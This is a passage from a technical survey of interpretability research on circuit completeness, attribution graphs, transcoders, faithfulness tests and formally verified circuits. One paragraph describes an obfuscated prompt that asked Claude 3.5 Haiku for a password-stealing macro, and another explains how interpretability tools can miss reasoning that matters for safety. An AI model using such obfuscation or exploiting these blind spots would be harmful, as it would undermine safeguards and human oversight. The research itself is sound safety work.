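Traces containing about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. At 1%, they recovered the tokens that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Beyond that point, greater accuracy required traces about ten times as large. The small traces consisted mostly of edges from early layers, while the edges added in larger traces came increasingly from attention heads in late layers. Predicting rarer words tended to require larger traces.

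These percentages depend heavily on how the edges are chosen. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), written by the same group a few months earlier, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It ranked edges by size without dividing by the total entering each node. The error fell roughly linearly as the trace grew, and traces with 30% of OLMo2-7B's edges recovered little more than the most likely token. The later method needed about 0.1% of the edges to recover that token, in a group of models that included OLMo2-7B. The difference must come largely from how the edges were chosen, so the earlier result is weak evidence that the computation itself is dense.

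The later figures are upper limits too, since a better search might find smaller traces. Kervadec and colleagues chose edges without measuring each one's causal effect, which would have taken too much computation. They also used zero ablation, despite its known drawbacks. In their earlier paper, they warn that a sparse circuit may be only one of many redundant pathways.

### Complete or small

The final improvements in accuracy can require most of a circuit's edges. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this for indirect object identification in two versions of GPT-2 small. Both had further training on the same text, but Elimadi trained one adversarially, disturbing its input to make predictions harder. Both still preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts. The table gives the first circuit size, from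 a fixed list, at which EAP-IG reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the model with ordinary training, raising faithfulness from 85% to 95% required expanding the circuit from 3% of the model's edges to about half. Adversarial training greatly reduced the number of extra edges needed, so that number depends on the model as well as the task.

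When components add their contributions, making a circuit smaller makes it less complete. Chen and colleagues showed that a complete circuit must include every input to an ADDER gate. This is easy with two inputs, but with about ninety readers, dozens of brakes and hundreds of early heads that each contribute almost nothing, any cutoff is arbitrary and leaves out many small contributions, as in Chinchilla 70B.

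One response is to publish the whole curve of accuracy against circuit size, as Kervadec and colleagues do, and let readers choose a point on it. They suggest 0.1% of the edges as a rough minimum for a circuit that represents a model's processing. This minimum seems too general, because the figure changed so much with their own method and traces must be much larger for rare words.

Gao and Gao propose describing a large group of heads by the direction it reads or writes in the residual stream. In their two-class tasks, for example, all the writers add the sentence's class along a single direction. This shortens the explanation without implying that only a few heads are involved, and researchers can test it by comparing the effect of removing that direction with the effect of removing a random one. But a short description can also be incomplete. When Gao and Gao removed the gate's direction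 from the queries of every head in layers 23 to 35, about half of the gate's effect on the answer remained, and they could not determine how the rest reached the output.

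## Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gao and Gao proposed describing a large group of heads by the direction they share in the residual stream. Researchers at Anthropic had already stopped using heads and neurons as nodes. They replace a model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of units that are easier to interpret, and trace circuits through it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

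The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how the substitute model's units influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. The graph also includes error nodes, which represent whatever the substitute did not reproduce. Researchers can use these nodes, without ablating anything, to quantify part of what a graph leaves out.

### Replacing the MLPs

Most MLP neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using many more units than the MLP has neurons. Only a few of these units, called features, are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as text about Texas.

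An ordinary transcoder replaces the MLP in one layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all the MLPs together. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

reconstructed output at layer L = sum of (activation × output vector for layer L), over the active features in layers 1 to L

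The training objective combines the squared error of this reconstruction with a penalty on active features. Larger transcoders had lower error in both models, but Haiku was much harder to reconstruct. The table describes the largest transcoder for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
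| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With three times as many features, Haiku's transcoder still had nearly twice the error.

The errors also build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

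### A graph for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute until it reproduces the model exactly:

1. They run the original model and store its attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each token. They also store the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, but keep the stored patterns and factors fixed.
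3. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. Each of these differences is an error node.

Error nodes add back whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, so the local replacement model's output is guaranteed to match the original model's. The match would hold even with a useless transcoder, so it doesn't measure the transcoder's quality.

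Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature to a target feature is

edge = source's activation × weight

where the weight adds up every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backwards stops when it reaches one.

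Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features that promote the name of a capital together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a route from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the step through Texas, though it doesn't show how much else contributes to the answer.

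A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes with the most influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the parts they find interesting.

Each graph covers one prompt, and another prompt with the same answer may use different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specialised features, so using a larger one to reduce reconstruction error can make it harder to find a circuit that covers a whole task.

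### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph in two ways, both based on the same calculation. They divide the absolute size of each edge by the total for all edges entering the same node, so each node's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of these values along its edges. A node's influence on the answer is the total strength of all the paths from it to the answer.

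Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out the two definitions:

- The *completeness score* is the share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes. Nodes with more influence on the answer count for more.
- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features alone.

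Suppose a graph has one token, two features, A and B, and an answer. The token feeds A, A feeds B and the answer, and B feeds the answer. Error nodes feed A, B and the answer.

| Node | Input from the token or features | Input from error nodes | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.3 from A, 0.6 from B | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 from A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.8 from the token | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 |

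If we average over the three nodes with inputs and give the answer itself a weight of 1, then

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.76

Two paths lead from the token to the answer, one directly from A and one through B:

replacement = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.48

The replacement score is lower because losses to errors compound at every step. In a simple chain where each node gets 20% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.80 at any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

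Ameisen and colleagues give example scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". With the cross-layer transcoder, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Shorter paths probably explain much of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

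Pruning lowers the scores because anything removed from the graph counts as error. The next table is for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which continues with "SG".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

These example graphs appear to be for the 18-layer model, so their scores should not be read as Haiku's. The hand-drawn diagrams leave out even more, including necessary but uninteresting parts such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the diagrams for this reason.

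In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared ways of training a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. Their own method sets a total number of active features for each token and learns during training how to divide them between layers.

| Training method | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Completeness | Replacement |
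|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, as in Anthropic's transcoders | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Same number of features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Zhuo and colleagues' method | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even with the best method, more than a third of the influence on the answer came from error nodes. Doubling the number of available features lowered reconstruction error by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features, but Zhuo and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of feature counts.

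In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested four methods and found that JumpReLU had the highest reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. A graph can therefore get a better score just by having more nodes. They point out that using all of a model's MLP neurons as nodes gives a replacement score of 1. That graph would have no reconstruction errors, but it would be no easier to understand than the model.

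### What the error nodes hide

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. One of their best-known results is that Haiku plans rhymes, activating features for words that could end the second line of a couplet before it starts that line. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether Haiku had not planned rhymes in the others or the transcoder had missed the features.

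Error nodes sometimes hide most of the computation behind a response. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a macro that steals passwords, in a prompt with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

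Lindsey and colleagues were not surprised by this, since the transcoder had learned from more typical text. But it is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter. They warn that their method would quite likely miss reasoning important for safety. If it found no sign of a dangerous mechanism, they would treat that as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

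Error nodes make this kind of gap visible, and a low score is a reason not to trust the graph. The remaining gaps do not affect either score, so a graph could score 1 and still have all of them.

### Why the model attends where it does

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to the token it came from. For example, one prompt mentions happy visits to Aunt Sally and then breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the answer. These edges show that Haiku copied the name, but not that it chose this name because "Aunt" came before it. Researchers had already traced this step to induction heads in much smaller models.

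The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces the answer to features on the letter B, but it does not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year. In Chinchilla 70B, the content gatherers perform this step. Neither score drops in such cases, because a frozen attention pattern is part of an edge and has no error node.

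In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention to the graphs. A head's queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream. If we write each residual stream as a sum of features, the score for how well a query matches a key becomes a sum over pairs:

attention score = sum of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × how well the head matches the pair) + terms for bias and error

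With 100 active features at each token, 10,000 pairs of features contribute to a single attention score, but researchers can rank the pairs by contribution and examine the top ones. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions query-key attributions. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they know which heads need explaining.

To do this, Kamath and colleagues had to give up the cross-layer transcoder, because the number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They instead used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features, on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then passes through at most one layer of attention. The disadvantage is that one feature's influence on another through an MLP is no longer linear,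 so an edge may hold only for small changes around the given prompt.

The new graphs explained much of the Aunt Sally case. On the first "Sally", features for first names made certain heads attend to "Aunt", a title that comes before a name. The "Sally" token could then carry the information that it was an aunt's name. At the end of the prompt, other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They did not study the role of word order, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

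In the multiple-choice example, a small group of heads attended to option B because features there marked it as a correct answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They then tried to find out how Haiku had identified the correct answer. The graph pointed to features for the end of World War II in the question and for 1945 as the year it ended, but error nodes obscured the connections between them. Explaining the attention patterns therefore still left a gap at an earlier step, where Haiku identified the correct answer.

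Kamath and colleagues also cannot fully explain an attention pattern from the score for one pair of tokens. How much a head attends to one token also depends on the scores of the others, so it may attend to that token mainly because something lowered the other scores. Their method calculates those scores too, but researchers must still search through them by hand.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaced the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (April 2025) breaks attention into many small heads, few of which are active at once. The team combined these heads with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit, but the model was too weak to show much else. In February 2026, the release notes for OpenMOSS's software package *Llamascopium* introduced "complete replacement models", which combine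 transcoders with sparse replacements for attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for attention.

"Complete" here means that both MLPs and attention have substitutes. These substitutes can still have reconstruction errors, and replacing more of the model creates more places where errors can occur. Kamath and colleagues had tried a replacement for attention but rejected it because errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

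### Features that stay silent

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, which keeps it readable when a transcoder has tens of millions of them. But a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question that are active by default when it replies to a user. Features for familiar people and facts suppress them. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive.

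A graph for that prompt leaves out the "can't answer" features because inactive features contribute nothing to any edge, and their absence does not lower either score. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking for features active on only one of the two. This works when a researcher already suspects what is being suppressed and can write a suitable second prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search could look for inactive features that switch on after a single ablation.

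Attribution graphs also omit backup components that are inactive in the intact model. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys of roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for the ones that were changed. Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score can reveal such backups, but the completeness score for attribution graphs covers only the intact run, so the two measures can disagree completely.

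### Whether the transcoder works like the model

A transcoder can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the MLPs it replaces. Its graph would then describe the wrong mechanism, even with no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two mechanisms "mechanistic faithfulness" and test for it by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

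On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. In a broader test on the 18-layer model, they made the same change in the model and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and much worse at predicting their size.

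The tests on individual prompts look more successful, but they are also easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. They also fixed the MLP outputs up to that layer in advance, which nearly guarantees that direct effects will match the graph. Only the later, indirect effects really test the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

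Such predictions are not always right, as an example from arithmetic shows. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, one set of features computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if Haiku had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

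Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. They think this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Redundancy may contribute too. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (April 2026) reports that most cross-layer transcoder features had no effect when ablated one at a time. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B.

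Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. The original network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The transcoder learned the same two functions when trained on random inputs. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this example and output all three 1s together. Using one active feature instead of three lowered the penalty, but the original network has no feature for this example.

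If we slightly increase the first number in the repeated example, only the first output of the original network rises. In the transcoder, the extra feature becomes more active and raises all three outputs. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output responds to each input, captures this difference. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the extra feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because neurons that represent several concepts at once would blur it.

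Shabalin and Piotrowski later compared Jacobians in real models, in a study of 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Many transcoder features were near copies of single MLP neurons, and in the later layers these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity. The near copies matched the MLP's Jacobian fairly well. The other features matched it poorly and varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different starting point.

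Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a substitute from only the most active neurons and a small learned correction. It had a higher reconstruction error than the transcoders, but its predictions were closer to the original model's, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little for the model's behaviour. They point out that many transcoder features represent specific concepts that no single neuron does, such as particular two-word phrases. But a graph made of such features may describe the transcoder more than the model.

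A further objection applies only to cross-layer transcoders. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the training objective favours skipping steps. They built a two-layer network by hand that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer checks the two pairs, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The resulting graph would have no reconstruction errors and so would score 1 on both measures, but it would omit the intermediate step on which the real network depends.

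This happens because a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little increase in Anthropic's penalty. One feature writing equally strongly to nine layers incurs about a third of the penalty for nine separate features. The penalty is therefore often lowest when early features do as much as possible.

The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder had the most active features in layer 16, about as many in layer 3, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues agree that early features perform some of the computation of later ones, but most of their active features were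 in the middle layers, where reconstruction was hardest.

Lange and colleagues also studied Gemma-2-2B reciting a standard software licence, at the point where the next word is "sell". With separate transcoders, they found late features that promote present-tense verbs in general. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead. Doing the same in a licence they had invented also shifted the predictions towards "-ing" words, such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer graph could be right. But memorisation alone does not easily explain the result on the invented licence.

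Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar risk in their own graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, some of which activated a feature for Denmark. The Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole chain to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the model does pass information back and forth between these features, the graph is wrong. The graph would still get a better replacement score, because a shorter path has fewer places for error nodes to enter.

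## Proofs and statistical tests for circuits

An attribution graph can get perfect scores and still omit a step that the model depends on. Scores such as faithfulness also apply only to the prompts that researchers tried. A statistical test limits the chance of a particular mistake, such as rejecting a good circuit because of an unlucky sample. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has run. But even a proof that a circuit is faithful does not show that it is complete.

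### Strict tests and easier ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests. Each starts from the assumption that the circuit is good and looks for evidence against it:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely as the model to get the higher score. The circuit fails if its chance of winning is clearly outside 40–60%.
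- *Independence.* After the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should reveal nothing about the intact model's score on the same prompt.
- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuit was known in advance.

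| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportion of one token | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Python docstrings | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

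Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because the 5% error rate limits only the chance of failing a circuit that meets the criterion. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test passes circuits that don't meet it. Those wrong passes matter most to someone worried about missing components.

The equivalence test also ignores how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the other half passes.

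The independence test comes closest to testing completeness. If a backup path survives when the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score will usually rise and fall with the intact model's, and the test will detect this. The minimality test works against completeness because it removes one edge at a time from an otherwise whole circuit, and so labels the edges of interchangeable paths as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit with little effect on faithfulness, but some of those edges may belong to backup paths.

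The researchers also designed two easier tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. Both assume at the start that the circuit is nothing special, so the chance of wrongly crediting it is at most 5%. Both GPT-2 small circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Removing any of the four circuits found by hand did more damage than removing random edges from outside it.

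When the replacement values came from similar prompts, corrupting the entire model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone for both GPT-2 small circuits. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

### Comparing a model and its circuit in one network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region makes a network produce a forbidden output. It calculates limits on the values that each part of the network can take, and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. It may instead find a counterexample or run out of time.

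Verifiers normally examine one network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to compare a model with its circuit by joining the two:

1. They place a copy of the network next to the original and feed both the same image.
2. In the copy, they fix every component outside the circuit at a constant, such as zero.
3. They ask the verifier whether any image in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

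If there is no such image, the circuit is input-robust:

|circuit(z, rest fixed) − model(z)| ≤ δ, for every image z in the region

This covers endlessly many images but only one choice of replacement values. The second guarantee, patching robustness, varies the replacements instead. The copy now processes a fixed reference image x, while the original processes any image z from the region. Components outside the circuit take the values they have in the original on z:

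|circuit(x, rest copied from the model on z) − model(x)| ≤ δ, for every z in the region and every reference image x

This amounts to resample ablation with every image in the region rather than a sample. Hadad and colleagues can also prove both guarantees together by joining three networks.

### Four grades of minimality

The whole network is always faithful to itself, so a proof of faithfulness is only useful if the circuit is also small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six components. Its inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match:

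- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six values. Equal values cancel, so v2 and v3 cancel, as do v4 and v5, and the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x2 for every input when the removed components are set to 0.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | all six |
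| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 is not subset-minimal, because we can remove v2 and v3 together. The circuit of v2 and v4 computes x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2 and fails if we remove either one, but it is twice as large as the circuit of v1 alone.

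Hadad and colleagues give the circuit v1 to v5 as an example that meets only the weakest grade. This seems to be a mistake, because removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal. The whole network is a better example because v6 does nothing.

Stronger grades of minimality take more checks to reach. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks. Repeated passes until no single component can be removed give a locally minimal circuit in at most about n² checks. A single greedy pass, like ACDC's, needs n checks. It reaches subset-minimality if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

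Hadad and colleagues prove that circuits with both robustness guarantees have this property under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images in the patching region must match the activations of a single image in that region. The second condition is hard to meet because components that process the same image tend to vary together.

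To find the smallest faithful circuit, the researchers search for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is the cardinally minimal circuit, again provided that adding components never breaks faithfulness. If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest collection that covers those sets is a lower limit on the circuit's size.

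### Circuits in four vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and on one that estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The nodes were neurons in the digit network, and in the other three they were convolutional filters, which detect patterns across an image. Each circuit covered three images and slightly altered versions of them. The tolerance usually applied only to the score of the correct class.

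The table compares proven circuits with circuits from an ordinary search that checked only the three original images. "Ordinary circuits that hold" is the share of circuits from the ordinary search that the verifier later found to satisfy the guarantee across the whole region. For patching, the ordinary search used zero ablation.

| Network | Guarantee | Average size, ordinary | Average size, proven | Ordinary circuits that hold | Time per proven circuit |
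|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 34 neurons | input | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 48 filters | input | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Photographs, 72 filters | input | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft, 8 filters | input | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Digits | patching | 20.0 | 17.0 | 58.0% | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | patching | 32.6 | 34.3 | 38.0% | 48 minutes |
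| Photographs | patching | 65.1 | 65.6 | 46.4% | 90 minutes |
| Aircraft | patching | 5.8 | 5.4 | 57.1% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than a second on average. Their circuits often failed on images that looked almost identical to the ones tested, which is a strong reason not to trust a score from a few inputs. But three images make a weak baseline, and a search that also tried many altered images might have done much better without any proof.

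The percentages leave out cases in which the verifier ran out of time. These made up 5% or less of the input tests, but 31% of the patching tests on photographs.

The size of the region strongly affects the size of the circuit. In the digit network, the average input-robust circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons when each pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01. For photographs, the patching-robust circuits already contained about nine-tenths of the filters. As a guarantee becomes broader or stricter, the circuit can grow until it explains little more than the whole network would.

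The search for blocking sets was practical only for the digit network, one image at a time. Testing every group of up to three neurons means considering more than 6,500 groups, and the researchers ran the work in 14 parallel processes. In some runs, the greedy circuit matched the lower limit on size, which proves that no smaller circuit has the same guarantee.

### Whether a certified circuit is complete

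The toy model joins two identical paths with an OR. If path 2 is fixed at "off", path 1 gives the same answer as the model on every input, so a circuit containing only path 1 is input-robust over any region. This circuit also meets all four grades of minimality, since nothing smaller works. The circuit with both paths is complete but fails even the weakest grade of minimality, because it still works after any single removal.

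Patching robustness can expose the omission, but only if the images include the right cases:

| Answer on the reference input | State of path 2, copied from another input | Output of circuit | Matches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | on | yes |
| on | on | on | yes |
| off | off | off | yes |
| off | on | on | no |

Only the last row rejects path 1. The region must include an input that switches path 2 on, and the reference inputs must include one whose answer is "off".

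The experiments on vision networks were unlikely to include such a pair, because the reference images for each classification circuit all belonged to one class and the replacement values came from nearly identical images. Those values still carry most of the information about the right answer, so components outside the circuit can keep functioning. With a small enough region, even a circuit with no components would pass. This happened once in the digit experiments, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that case from their results. The retained information also helps explain why some patching-robust circuits were smaller than those from zero ablation, which removes the information entirely.

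Extending the guarantees to a wider region would still not reveal a dormant backup. In the earlier example where B1 inhibits B2, all the replacement values for B2 come from the intact model, where B2 is inactive. The circuit of A and B1 could therefore satisfy both guarantees for every possible input, even though it is incomplete under Wang and colleagues' definition.

A verifier could in principle test that definition too, by comparing the circuit and the model after removing the same set K from both. This would take one query for every K, and a circuit of 16 neurons, about the average for digits, has 65,536 subsets. At the 45-second limit that Hadad and colleagues set for most queries, checking one circuit could take 34 days.

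Even that would not always identify a unique mechanism. In the XOR network, v1 alone and the pair v2 and v4 share no components, yet both are faithful on every input and pass the completeness test for every K. For example, if we remove v2 from the pair, it outputs v4, which is x1 ⊕ x2. If we remove v2 from the whole network, v3 no longer cancels, and the output is again x1 ⊕ x2. Because the components are combined by XOR, the same removal always changes both outputs equally. v1 therefore gets a perfect incompleteness score even though it omits four components, v2 to v5, each of which breaks the network if removed alone.

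Blocking sets may be more useful for studying completeness than the circuits that researchers derive from them. When removed heads are set to zero in the two-path model, each of the smallest blocking sets contains one head from path 1 and one from path 2. The smallest circuit that includes at least one head from every blocking set is a single path, but the sets together include all four heads. Someone interested in completeness could therefore keep the whole list of sets. Finding that list would require testing pairs of heads in this model, and larger groups in models with more backups.

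### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Faster computers may not solve this problem, because the number of possible circuits grows exponentially. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to answer various questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, with individual neurons as nodes. The NP-hard and coNP-hard problems in the table have no known algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The "complete" problems are the hardest in their class.

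| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
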